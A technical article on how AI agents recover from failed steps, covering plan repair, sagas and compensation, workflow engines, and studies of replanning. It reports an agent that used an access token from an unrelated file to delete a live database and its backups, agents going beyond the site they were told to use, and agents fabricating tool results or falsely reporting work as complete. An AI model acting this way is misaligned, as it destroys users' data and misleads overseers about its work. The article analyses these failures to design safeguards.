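Whether it is sensible to accept the sequence depends on what a and b left behind. If T is "fill the new database" and a and b only created some empty tables, the leftovers are harmless and Rewrite rejects the sequence needlessly. But suppose T is "take the customer's payment", a reserves the goods, b charges the card, and c, which should issue the receipt, fails. The second method does the same through another payment company, so the sequence a, b, a′, b′, c′ charges the customer twice. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER would accept it unless a precondition of the second method requires that the customer has not yet paid. An agent that switches methods halfway through a task should therefore list what the abandoned method has already done and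 check whether the new method can use each leftover, can ignore it, or needs it undone first.

Rewrite's strictness also has an advantage. Rewrite can reinterpret the actions already executed as the start of a different method. Suppose the agent exports the old table to a file, planning to copy the remaining settings over a direct connection, and the old database then goes offline. A second method also starts with an export but then loads the file. Rewrite can count the finished export as that method's first step and go straight to loading. The other two algorithms would have to start the second method from the current state, in which the export can no longer run.

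Zaidins and colleagues prove that IPyHOPPER can find every repair SHOPFixer can, and that IPyHOPPER and Rewrite can each find some that neither of the others can. IPyHOPPER's extra repairs come from its looser test, which could matter for safeguards. Suppose the author makes "a verified backup exists" a precondition of the method for retiring the old table, while the deletion itself requires only that the table exists. If a clean-up job then removes the backup, every remaining action can still run, so IPyHOPPER would find nothing to repair. SHOPFixer would detect that the method's precondition no longer holds. If the condition were on the deletion itself, both would catch the problem.

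### How often the repairs succeeded

Zaidins and colleagues used three standard planning domains in their experiments. In Openstacks, a manufacturer fills orders for combinations of products. In Rovers, vehicles on a planet collect samples and images. In Satellite, satellites point instruments at targets. The researchers generated plans and disturbed each one at a random point, for example by making a rover lose its data or a satellite lose power. The algorithms had five minutes to find each repair.

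| Domain | Disturbed plans | SHOPFixer | IPyHOPPER | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openstacks | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,455 | 1,500 |
| Rovers | 1,000 | 973 | 925 | 902 |
| Satellite | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 60–85%, depending on the problem |

Rewrite failed in Satellite because of how it defines a repair. In one case, an instrument lost its calibration after the satellite had calibrated it and turned to its target. Recalibrating is the obvious remedy, but the domain's methods always follow a calibration with an observation, so no valid plan calibrates twice in a row. Rewrite therefore correctly found no repair that fit its definition. The other two treated the preparation as failed and repeated it.

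Most of IPyHOPPER's failures were timeouts. When it reaches a dead end, it goes back to its most recent choice, even if that choice had nothing to do with the dead end. SHOPFixer uses its record of causal links to jump back further. Building that record takes time, so IPyHOPPER was usually faster on easy problems. But on the largest Rovers problem, IPyHOPPER repaired 36% of the disturbed plans, while SHOPFixer repaired all of them. Rewrite was generally the slowest because it plans everything again from the start. Zaidins and colleagues had to write their own version of Rewrite, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from its speed.

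Rewrite got a perfect score in Openstacks partly because the researchers added an action that resets an order from "started" to "waiting". They added it because many disturbances in the original domain left no way to finish an order. Planning domains usually describe how to do a job when everything works, and the same is true of many tools for AI agents. An agent can't work around a half-finished copy if none of its tools can clear or complete it.

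### Repairing the plan or starting again

Instead of repairing a plan, a planner can discard the unexecuted part and plan again from the current state. According to Zaidins and colleagues, Fox and colleagues showed in 2006 that repair can produce a new plan faster and with fewer changes than replanning. Fox and colleagues called the similarity between the new plan and the old one "plan stability".

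A simple measure of stability counts the steps that appear in only one of the two plans. After a failed copy, the remaining steps are to copy, check, switch, delete and post the summary. Replacing the copy with a restore removes one step and adds one, so the count is two. A fresh plan might replace copying, checking and switching with a single step that uses the migration service, so the count would be four.

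Stability matters most when other people rely on the plan. Zaidins and colleagues describe a traveller who has checked in a bag and ordered a meal at the airport when the airline cancels the flight. A stable repair switches the traveller to another flight with the same airline to the same city, so the hotel booking still stands, the bag stays where it is, and the traveller can finish and pay for the meal. The new flight may still arrive after the last train to the hotel, so the agent also has to check the later steps and repair any that no longer work. In the migration, a user who has approved the six steps needs to review only the new one after a small repair, whereas complete replanning largely invalidates the approval.

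Keeping a plan stable can also preserve a mistake. Suppose the billing system rejects the new database's address because it doesn't support that kind of database. Finding another way to fill the database wouldn't help, because the whole plan rests on the false assumption that the billing system can use it. Retry would reach this conclusion eventually, after exhausting the methods at each lower level. A language model that understands the error message could go directly to the right level and propose a different database. It therefore seems best to start with the smallest task that contains the failure, and to replan more broadly only if the error contradicts an assumption that the rest of the plan depends on.

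### How well language models replan

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (March 2026) tested this choice on 104 tasks on live websites. A model wrote a plan, and an agent carried out each step with clicks and other actions while a model judged whether the step had succeeded. If a step kept failing, the agent got one chance to replan. The model was instructed to decide first whether the plan was salvageable, then list only the remaining steps if it was or write a whole new plan if it wasn't.

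With GPT-5 nano, the main model, replanning substantially increased the share of steps completed and the share of tasks that succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little. The experiment pooled the results for continuing and starting over, so it doesn't show which worked better. Replanning also gave the agent more attempts at the task, which may account for part of the gain.

The new plans resembled human plans less than the original plans did. The table compares plans based on experts' annotations with plans that GPT-5 nano wrote in either plain English or the planning language PDDL.

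| | English, before | English, after | PDDL, before | PDDL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps with an exact counterpart | 60.6% | 56.1% | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Human steps missing from the plan | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| Model's steps with no human counterpart | 29.4% | 35.0% | 15.4% | 15.4% |

A plan that is less like a human's can still be better, because by then the model has seen how the website works. The increase in missing steps in the PDDL plans is more worrying, although some of it may come from the instruction to leave out completed steps. For an agent with safeguards to maintain, it would be important to know which steps disappeared and why.

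Better plans would have solved only part of the problem. Even with the human plans, GPT-5 nano completed just 36.4% of the tasks, compared with 29.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These were small models from 2025, and current ones would probably do much better. The judge also made mistakes. It disagreed with the researchers on 9 of 50 checks of individual steps, so the agent must sometimes have replanned after a step succeeded or carried on after one failed.

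When GPT-5 nano got stuck, it often ran a web search or guessed a link. Of the links it visited directly, 32% led to pages that didn't exist, and 16.7% of all its actions took place outside the website it was supposed to use. For example, it might answer a sports question from Wikipedia instead of the site the user named. The task may then look complete even though the agent didn't do what the user asked.

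### What the new route must preserve

A substitute for a failed step has to satisfy more conditions than reaching the same result. Let N be the facts that the goal or later steps needed from the failed step, and K the facts that the rest of the plan and its safeguards rely on. As before, eff⁺ and eff⁻ are the facts that an action adds and removes. A substitute action must be applicable in the current state and also satisfy

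N ⊆ eff⁺

K ∩ eff⁻ = ∅

The first line means that the action supplies what the failed step should have supplied, and the second means that it destroys nothing the plan still needs. If the new route has several steps, the facts in K must hold for as long as something relies on them.

The agent may need to adjust its safeguards when it changes route. Suppose the copy fails and the agent restores the backup into the new database instead. Any error made when creating the backup is now in the new database too, so the backup is no longer an independent fallback, as it would have been after a direct copy. Checking the new records against the backup would not reveal such an error, because both would contain it. The agent therefore has to compare the new records with the old table before deleting the table.

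Agents do not reliably make such adjustments. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Detour Is the Danger* that an agent recovering from a failure can deliver the requested result while dropping protections that the original workflow required.

A route must also stay within the permission the user has given, but the formulas don't include this requirement. A planner treats an action as available if its preconditions hold. If the agent's account lacks the rights to delete the old table, a working password for another account would satisfy the preconditions, whether or not the agent was meant to use it.

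| Substitute | Removes the old table? | Leaves everything else intact? | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the entire old database from the hosting company's control panel | Yes | No | No |
| Log in with an administrator's password from a settings file | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ask the administrator to delete the table | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second option may bypass a deliberate limit on the agent's rights, and a user who asks for a deletion has not given the agent permission to use every password it can find. It is still the most tempting option, because it produces exactly the result the user wanted.

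In April 2026, an agent working for PocketOS, a maker of car rental software, apparently broke all of these conditions at once while using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, the founder, Jer Crane, said the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into "a credential mismatch". eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* reports that, without asking Crane what to do, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a live storage volume and its backups.

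The hosting company, Railway, has confirmed the outline of the incident. In a post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the database belonged to a customer and reproduces the deletion command. The evidence that the deletion was a workaround comes from Crane and from the agent's explanation afterwards, which may not describe what led to the action. In *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, Mallett (2026) quotes the agent as saying it had tried to "fix" the mismatch, "when I should have asked you first or found a non-destructive solution". The outage lasted 30 hours. Railway later restored the data, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

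Deleting a volume does not make two credentials match, so the substitute would have failed even the simplest test above. RAE could not have chosen it unless somebody had written "delete the storage volume" into the library as a method for fixing a login problem. A language model has no such library and can invent a method on the spot. This helps it get around obstacles that nobody foresaw, but nobody has reviewed the new method before it runs. The harness should check each substitute against the same safeguards as the original step, and the agent's credentials should work only on the systems its task involves. If its token had been restricted to the test environment, the agent at PocketOS could have made the same bad decision without reaching the live data.

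## Aborting and undoing completed steps

When neither a retry nor another route works, the agent can give up on the plan, but the completed steps keep their effects. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a flight and a hotel and then fails to book a car. If it stops there, the user has paid for a trip that can't go ahead as planned. Either finishing the bookings or cancelling them would be better.

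In the billing migration, the damage depends on where the agent stops. Stopping after the copy is harmless, but stopping halfway through the switch would leave the billing servers split between two databases, which is worse than having them all on either one. An agent that aborts therefore has to work out which completed steps to undo, and in what order.

### Sagas

A database can undo an unfinished transaction automatically, but this works poorly for a job that takes hours or involves several systems. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) points out that long transactions hold database resources and delay shorter ones, and proposes writing a long transaction as a sequence of short ones, called a saga. Other users' transactions can run in between. The system guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions make up for the part that ran.

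Call the steps T₁ to Tₙ and their compensations C₁ to Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the full sequence is

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

The compensations run in reverse order because undoing a later step may require something that an earlier step produced. In the migration, the agent compensates for the deletion by restoring the old table from the backup, and for the backup by removing the backup file. If it removed the file first, it could not restore the table.

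Some steps need no compensation. *Managing data consistency in a microservice architecture using Sagas* (2019) gives the example of a shop that creates an order, reserves the customer's credit and approves the order. Reserving the credit can fail, so the shop needs a way to reject an order it has already created. It doesn't need a way to release the credit, because the approval cannot fail, and the approval needs no compensation because nothing comes after it.

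Undoing the completed steps is called backward recovery. In forward recovery, the system instead repeats the failed step and continues to the end. AWS's *Saga patterns* describes these two options as compensation and continuation.

### What compensation leaves behind

A compensation reverses a step's intended effect but doesn't necessarily restore the earlier state, as *Fault tolerance and data consistency using distributed sagas* points out. Cancelling a flight may incur a fee, and a refund leaves two entries on the customer's bank statement. Audit records also remain, according to arc42's *Saga pattern*, as does anything others have already seen.

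Other programs may use a step's result before the agent undoes the step. *Global scheduling for flexible transactions in heterogeneous distributed database systems* (Zhang, Nodine and Bhargava, 2001) gives an example with three numbers, where a and b must both stay greater than c. One transaction is supposed to lower b and c by 1, and a second copies b into a.

| Event | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
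| Start | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| The first transaction lowers b | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| The second transaction copies b into a | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The first transaction fails to lower c | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The compensation raises b again | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The compensation restores b correctly, but a is no longer greater than c. Repairing a as well would require knowing what had read b in the meantime.

Zhang and colleagues prevent this by making other transactions wait. Let W be the data that a step wrote and A the data that another of the system's transactions reads or writes between the step and its compensation. They require

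W ∩ A = ∅

This delays any transaction that needs the data until the plan commits or the compensation has run. Labeling unfinished work is a precaution that causes less delay. The shop in the earlier example creates each order as "pending" and changes it to "approved" only at the end, so other programs can tell that the order may still disappear. The agent could likewise mark the new billing database as provisional until the check passes.

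Neither method helps with a chat message that colleagues have read. The agent can post a correction, but somebody may already have acted on the original. Messages to people therefore belong as late in the plan as possible.

### Compensatable, retriable and pivot steps

Zhang and colleagues sort steps by whether the system can undo them (compensatable) and whether repeating them will eventually work (retriable). In a bank transfer, the withdrawal is compensatable because the bank can pay the money back, but it isn't retriable, since the account may not hold enough money however often the system tries. The deposit is retriable because accounts usually have no upper limit. It isn't compensatable, because the recipient may spend the money before the system tries to take it back.

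Buying a non-refundable plane ticket can't be undone, and retrying a failed purchase won't help if the flight is full. Such a step is a pivot, and once it succeeds, the plan can only go forward. Microsoft calls it the point of no return and says that every later action must then complete.

A step is "retriable" if it will succeed after a finite number of attempts and is idempotent, meaning safe to repeat. This is a much stronger claim than "worth retrying". For example, a copy blocked by a locked table is worth retrying, but it isn't retriable if the new database might reject the records.

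Other authors use "pivot" more broadly. *Ensuring Required Failure Atomicity of Composite Web Services* (Bhiri, Perrin and Godart, 2005) defines a pivot as any step with permanent effects, even a retriable one, so the deposit could count as one. Microsoft also uses the word for the last step that the system can undo or the first that it can safely repeat.

### The ordering rule

These classes determine a safe order for the steps. Suppose step k of n fails and leaves no effects of its own. The agent can go back only if it can undo everything before step k, and it can go forward only if step k and everything after it will eventually succeed. To be safe wherever it fails, a plan must meet this condition for every k:

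steps 1 to k − 1 are all compensatable, or steps k to n are all retriable

Once the first non-compensatable step succeeds, the agent can't undo it, so every later step must be retriable. The steps before it are all compensatable, and the step itself is either retriable or a pivot. A safe plan therefore consists of compensatable steps, then at most one pivot, then only retriable steps.

The converse of the rule also holds. If a plan has this order and fails at or before the pivot, the agent undoes the completed steps. If it fails after the pivot, the agent repeats the failed step until it succeeds and then finishes the plan. Both endings should be on the user's list of acceptable outcomes. Bhiri and colleagues check this before anything runs, and accept a design only if every possible end state is on the list.

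Two pivots break the rule whichever runs first. If an agent buys a non-refundable flight and then finds that the only hotel, also non-refundable, is full, it cannot undo the purchase and may be unable to complete the trip. The agent can avoid this by booking a refundable room, which is compensatable, before buying the flight.

Alternative routes make more plans safe. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a customer buys a non-refundable ticket, which is the pivot, and then needs either a rental car or a seat in a limousine. The car rental may fail, but the plan can still finish if a limousine seat is certain. Each task after a pivot therefore needs at least one route that will eventually work.

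### Compensations for the migration

The table gives a compensation for each step of the migration and the class that follows from it.

| Step | Compensation | Sure to succeed if repeated? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up | Remove the backup file | No, the disk may stay full | Compensatable |
| 2. Copy | Empty the new database | No, it may reject the records | Compensatable |
| 3. Check | None, because it changes nothing | No, the amounts may really differ | Compensatable |
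| 4. Switch | Set the old address again | No, billing may reject the new address | Compensatable |
| 5. Delete | Restore the table and its access rights from the backup | No, the agent may lack the rights | Compensatable with a good backup, otherwise a pivot |
| 6. Post summary | Post a correction | Yes, once the chat service is working | Retriable |

With a good backup, the agent can still roll back after deleting the table, so the plan has no pivot. If the backup fails, or a clean-up job later removes it, the same delete command becomes a pivot. The harness should therefore classify a destructive step immediately before running it, based on the current state.

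The deletion still needs its safeguard when the plan follows the ordering rule. Without a backup, the plan has four compensatable steps, a pivot and a retriable step, which is a permitted order. The rule covers failures that the agent notices in time. The backup also protects against a faulty copy that passed the check, which may go unnoticed until after the deletion.

The rule also doesn't protect the user while the plan is running. It allows the agent to delete the table before the switch only if there is a backup, because the billing system might permanently reject the new address and the agent would then need to restore the table. The company couldn't send invoices until the agent had restored it.

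### Aborting after step 3 and after step 5

Suppose the first three steps succeed, but the billing system rejects the new address and the agent finds no alternative. The saga sequence starts with the compensation for step 3. Starting there assumes that the attempted switch changed nothing, so the agent has to confirm that first. If some billing servers did accept the new address, the agent must send the old address to all of them before it empties the new database.

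The agent doesn't need to undo the check. The copy is harmless at first, but it goes out of date as soon as the company issues another invoice, and somebody could later mistake it for the live data. The agent should empty the new database, or label it as abandoned if the user wants to keep it. It can leave the backup in place, since that only takes up some disk space.

An abort after step 5 takes more work. Suppose the old table is gone, billing has been running from the new database for a day, and the connection keeps dropping, so the user wants to go back. A reasonable sequence would be:

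1. Pause billing so that it writes no invoices during the change.
2. Restore the old table and its access rights from the backup, and check the records.
3. Copy over any invoices that billing has written to the new database since the switch.
4. Set the old address, confirm that billing can open an old invoice and a recent one, and restart billing.
5. Empty the new database.

The third action saves work that the company did after the switch, which a plain reversal would destroy. It does not undo any step of the plan. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* likewise notes that the undo order need not mirror the original order exactly, and that some undo steps can run in parallel.

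Microsoft also describes recording, as the plan runs, how to undo each step. For the migration, the agent should save the old address before the switch and the table's access rights before the deletion, because it may not be able to look them up afterwards.

Without a backup, the agent could rebuild the old table only from the new database. That would be enough if the connection were the only problem. But if the user wanted to go back because the copy had rounded every amount, the rebuilt table would contain the same rounded amounts.

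### SagaLLM

In an ordinary saga, a developer writes the steps and their compensations in advance. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the idea to plans written by language models. In its main example, a model plans a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a budget of $5,000, and the user approves it. The system then books a flight, a hotel, a train, another hotel and the return flight. The compensation for each booking is to cancel it, which may involve a fee.

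SagaLLM stores the inputs, outputs and reasoning of every step outside the model's context, along with a graph of which steps depend on which. If a booking for a trip fails, the system uses the graph to work out which other bookings to cancel and in what order. The model then replans only the affected part.

In March 2025, Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM and four models on four scheduling problems from REALM-Bench, a set of planning tasks. In one problem, a driver is collecting friends before a wedding when an accident triples all travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1 wrote a new schedule in which he leaves for the airport at 1:05, although he had already reached it at 12:40. An agent that loses track of its completed steps can't undo them correctly, so it makes sense to keep a record of them outside the model.

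However, the tests are weak evidence about compensation. They involved rearranging schedules, not reversing changes in a working system, and Chang and Geng describe individual cases without giving success rates. OpenAI's o1 also found a workable schedule for the wedding without SagaLLM.

### Robust Agent Compensation

RAC, Perera and colleagues' system, lets the agent choose its steps as usual and records every tool call in a permanent log. When a call fails, RAC repeats it unless the error looks permanent, then asks a model for an alternative tool. If neither works, it goes backwards through the log and runs the compensating action for each completed call, taking the details it needs, such as a booking reference, from the call's original inputs and reply. Finally, it adds a summary of what it undid to the agent's context.

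Perera and colleagues criticise SagaLLM for relying on a model to find each compensation and its inputs, since the model may make them up. RAC can read this information from the developer's settings or the tool's own description. For example, the description of `book_flight` can name `cancel_flight` as its compensation for every agent that uses the tool. If the information is missing, RAC also uses a model to find it, as it did in most of the experiments, so the comparison between the two systems doesn't test this criticism.

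Perera and colleagues come closer in a small additional experiment, in which they also ran RAC on seven problems with compensations that people had specified. In the main results, RAC succeeded in every run whether people specified the compensations or a model found them, although a later table gives only one success in three for one of these problems when a model found them. On two problems, RAC carried out no compensations when a model had to find them, but averaged 6 and 3.3 when people had specified them. The model may have overlooked some, or the runs may have gone differently.

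The main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, SagaLLM and RAC succeeded in 97–100% of runs, compared with 45–91% for ordinary agents. But passing the customer to a human could count as a success. RAC fully completed 99% of the telecom tasks, and SagaLLM only 2%.

On five REALM-Bench problems whose descriptions mentioned the possible failures, ordinary agents succeeded in every run, so neither SagaLLM nor RAC could improve on their success rate. On one problem, SagaLLM used 250,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), while RAC used 10,000.

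Three other problems involved failures that the task description didn't mention. In the first, machines broke down temporarily, so retrying was enough. In the second, they broke down permanently, and the agent had to stop without leaving anything half-done. In the third, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the last booking always failed, so it had to cancel the other two. The table shows successes out of three runs.

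| Problem | Model | Ordinary agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary breakdown | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Permanent breakdown | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Group booking | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RAC did best overall, but with the stronger model every system failed the group booking, which is the clearest test of undoing completed steps. Perera and colleagues blame hallucinations for the drop, but with only three runs, it could also be chance.

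The SagaLLM results are also uncertain because its published code didn't work, and Perera and colleagues repaired it themselves after its authors didn't reply. They limited it to three rounds of planning. Without that limit and the cap on tokens, SagaLLM used 5 million tokens on the permanent breakdown and carried out 34,000 unnecessary compensations before stopping.

### Missing and failed compensations

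If RAC can't find a compensation for a call, it treats the call as having had no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this default because many harmless calls, such as printing a line of text, have no opposite, and reporting an error each time would interrupt normal work. RAC also always undoes the whole plan.

Together, these two choices could be disastrous for the migration. Suppose nobody has specified a compensation for deleting a table, and the chat summary then fails permanently. Following its published procedure, RAC would work backwards as follows:

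| Completed step | What RAC does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Delete | Finds no compensation and moves on | The old table is still gone |
| 4. Switch | Sets the old address | Billing looks for a table that no longer exists |
| 3. Check | Moves on | No change |
| 2. Copy | Empties the new database | Only the backup still holds the records |
| 1. Back up | Removes the backup file | No records are left |

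The company would lose all its billing records because a chat message didn't go out. A safer default is to treat any step that changes something as irreversible unless it has a specified compensation. The agent would then never roll back past the deletion. Tool descriptions must distinguish calls that change nothing from calls that can't be reversed, because a missing compensation could mean either. A failed optional step should also never trigger a rollback.

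A compensation can also fail when the agent runs it. Zhang and colleagues assume that it will succeed if the system keeps trying, which is plausible for setting an address but less so for restoring a table, because the disk may be full, for example. If a compensation fails in RAC, the system reports the error to the user.

It is better to find such problems before running the step that might need undoing. A test restore before the deletion shows that the backup is readable and that there is room for the table. During an abort, the agent should not run any compensation that depends on one that has failed. If it can't restore the old table, it should leave billing on the new database, even if the connection is unreliable, and keep both the new records and the backup.

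## Continuing without the step and reporting the gap

An agent can continue a plan after a step fails permanently if no important remaining step depends on the failed step's effect and the plan loses no safeguard. For example, a chat summary that fails to send meets both conditions. If the agent continues, it has to report what is missing, which agents often fail to do.

### Finding the affected steps

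Suppose instead that the comparison tool crashes, so the agent can't check the copied records. Continuing could put faulty records into use and destroy the correct ones. Judged by the commands alone, this failure looks no worse than a missing chat message, because the switch and the deletion would both still run. The agent has seen no wrong amounts, but that isn't evidence that the copy is correct, because it hasn't compared any.

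If the plan lists its safeguards as preconditions, the agent can follow the dependencies forward from the failed step, as in the deletion test, to see which later steps can no longer run.

| Failed step | Steps that can no longer run | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up | 5 | Copy, check and switch, but keep the old table |
| 3. Check (could not run) | 4, 5 | Stop before the switch |
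| 5. Delete | None | Post a summary and report that the table is still there |
| 6. Post summary | None | Finish and report that the message did not go out |

No other step depends on the deletion, but the user asked for it, so finishing without it gives only a partial result. The agent needs to know that the user would accept that. Similarly, if the only hotel for a trip is full, the agent can still book the flight, but the user may not want a flight without a room. The agent should therefore check that the remaining steps lead to an outcome the user has listed as acceptable.

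It should also check what the failed step left behind. An optional step that tidies the new table could crash halfway and leave the table locked, which would stop billing.

The build tool make, which compiles programs from many files, has long followed dependencies this way. According to GNU's manual, make normally stops when a command fails. With the option `-k`, it skips anything that depends directly or indirectly on the failed result, builds everything else it can, and still returns an error status at the end. With `-i`, it prints a message about each error but otherwise treats the command as successful.

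An agent that continues without the step should behave like `make -k`, although make has not always reported failures correctly. According to a note in NetBSD's test files, its version of make in 1993 always returned a success status with `-k`, even after a failure. A 2001 fix covered only some cases.

### What workflow engines do with dependent steps

After a step fails, a workflow engine can cancel the steps that depend on it, skip them, run them anyway, or stop the whole workflow. Apache Airflow, which runs scheduled data-processing jobs, lets developers choose a "trigger rule" for each step. Argo Workflows, which runs jobs on computer clusters, uses logical conditions (*Enhanced Depends Logic*).

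| Dependent steps | Airflow | Argo Workflows | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel | `all_success` (default), after a failure | `task.Succeeded` | Steps that need the result, such as the deletion after a failed backup |
| Skip | `all_success`, after a skipped step | `task.Succeeded` | Branches that nobody needs this time |
| Run regardless | `all_done` | `task.Succeeded \|\| task.Failed \|\| task.Errored` | Clean-up and reports |
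| Stop everything | `fail_fast=True` | Default | Plans where one failure casts doubt on all the remaining steps |

Cancelling and skipping both keep a step from running, but Airflow counts a cancelled final step as a failure and a skipped one as acceptable. A harness should therefore not record a failed backup as "skipped". In Argo, a condition that names only the task, such as `backup`, is met if the task is skipped or succeeds, so a deletion that depends on it would run without a backup. To require a successful backup, the condition has to be `backup.Succeeded`.

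Argo's conditions can also express the case in which either of two backups is enough:

`(disk-backup.Succeeded || cloud-backup.Succeeded) && check.Succeeded && switch.Succeeded`

Airflow applies one rule to all the steps directly before the deletion. `all_success` would require both backups, while `all_done_min_one_success` would allow the deletion even if both backups failed, as long as the switch succeeded. The developer can add an intermediate step that succeeds if either backup does, and make the deletion depend on that step, the check and the switch.

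A summary step should run even if earlier steps fail, but its text must reflect what happened. If the agent wrote "the old table is gone" when it made the plan, posting that message after a failed deletion would mislead the team. Airflow's `always` rule is unsuitable here because it ignores dependencies, so the summary could go out before the migration has finished.

Stopping everything is too drastic when a disk is full, but it is appropriate when, for example, the billing system turns out not to support the new kind of database. Argo Workflows' *DAG* explains that by default the engine starts no new steps after a failure but lets running ones finish. The condition for the two backups therefore works only if the developer turns this default off. Airflow's version is harsher. According to Astronomer, which sells a hosted version of Airflow, it marks running steps as failed and the rest as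 skipped, although clean-up steps still run.

An engine can also mark a run as successful when some of its steps failed. Apache Airflow's *Dag Runs* explains that a run's status depends only on its final steps, which are those that no other step depends on. If the chat summary is the only final step, runs regardless of earlier failures, and succeeds, Airflow marks the whole run as a success, even if the backup failed and the deletion never ran. Airflow recommends adding a "watcher", a step that depends on every other step and makes the run fail if any of them did.

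Even then, Airflow has only two final statuses for a run. A migration that did everything except send its chat message would count as failed, just like one that never moved billing, so the user needs a report that distinguishes the two.

### Making the agent state that a tool failed

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (September 2026) tested whether a model admits that it could not get a piece of information. Each of its 1,024 items asked for an exact value from a fictional company system, such as an account balance. The model had to call a tool, and every call returned the same unusable reply, so retrying could not help. In 336 items, the requested information was outside the tool's stated scope, so a model could truthfully blame the tool's limits. The main analysis therefore used the other 688.

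A response counted as dishonest if it presented a value without a warning or gave a false reason for withholding one, such as an invented privacy policy. When the model was prompted to base its answer on the tool's result, 14.1% of responses were dishonest. The table gives the rate for each kind of reply.

| Status | Content of the reply | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Server error or timeout | 0.0% |
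| Success | Cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Success | No data | 8.1% |
| Success | Required field missing | 14.0% |
| Success | Outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Success | Unreadable characters | 23.3% |
| Success | Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |

Repeating a placeholder as if it were the answer also counted as dishonest. Doing so is less misleading than inventing a balance, and counting it may partly explain the highest figure.

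The researchers then added a short instruction to the prompt that required the model to write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering. This reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87%, with 92 items improving and one getting worse. Two other versions told the model to verify the result but gave it no failure status to report, and they left rates of 4.5% and 6.5%. The researchers conclude that the model needs an explicit alternative to answering. None of the nine agent frameworks they audited specified what a model should do when a tool fails.

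The instruction also listed most of the kinds of faulty reply in the test, which may explain some of the improvement. Because every reply was unusable, the results don't show how often the model would reject a good one.

The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now old, and the tools were stand-ins that returned fixed replies. A larger model from the same family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the responses, and one person checked a sample of only 30. Tests on three other models did not include the status flag.

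The flag should help most when the model can detect that something is wrong with the reply. If a tool returns a tidy table with half the rows missing, the model may accept it (the silent ingestion described earlier) and write `OK`.

### False reports of success

In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) examined reports on much larger pieces of work. They gave nine models 69 programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests that built on the agent's own code. A "step" here is a whole request, such as upgrading an interpreter to the next version of a language, with a time budget of two to four hours. They graded every step with tests that were mostly hidden from the agent.

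In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and named no problem, according to a sample of 2,157 final reports. In another 26%, the agent named a failing check or missing feature but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Agents blamed the time limit in only 3% of reports, and 19% of failed steps ended without a final report.

Agents also reported completion without naming a problem in 73% of the steps that passed. Since 65% of all steps failed, the chance that a step had failed despite such a report was

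(0.65 × 0.52) / (0.65 × 0.52 + 0.35 × 0.73) ≈ 57%

A report of completion thus lowered the chance of failure only from 65% to 57%. It was more informative for the two Claude models.

| Model | All steps that failed | Steps that failed despite a report of completion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |
| All nine models | 65% | 57% |

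Opus 5.5 named a gap in 68% of its failed steps and Fable 5.1 in 52%, compared with at most 37% for any other model. Opus 5.5 also labelled the reports, but it was not told which model had written them or whether the step had passed.

Many of the false reports were probably mistakes. A step failed if it missed any requirement. In the tasks about making code faster, 88% of the failed steps produced correct output but were not faster than the reference solution. Zeng and colleagues found that agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. An agent that misreads a specification will write tests that confirm the misreading. Successful runs more often compared their work with an independent source, such as the original application.

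In other cases, the agent had seen the problem. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got an invalid number where the documentation specified zero, accepted it because the inherited code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left.

An unreported failure can also spoil later work. Agents passed 70% of the steps that followed a passed step, but only 14% of those that followed a failed one. Weaker models and harder tasks would account for part of this difference, but an agent that treats a failed step as successful has no reason to repair it before continuing.

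Customer-service agents make similar claims. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 runs by eight models on τ²-bench. The agent claimed to have completed the action in 45% of failed airline tasks and 48% of failed retail tasks. For example, an agent might confirm a refund that is not in the database. Across all tasks, the share of failures with such a claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The latter model often inferred that an action must have worked instead of checking.

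In the telecom tasks, where the simulated user could check the result independently, the share was only 3%. Advani cautions that a single domain with 15 such cases is too little evidence to establish the reason.

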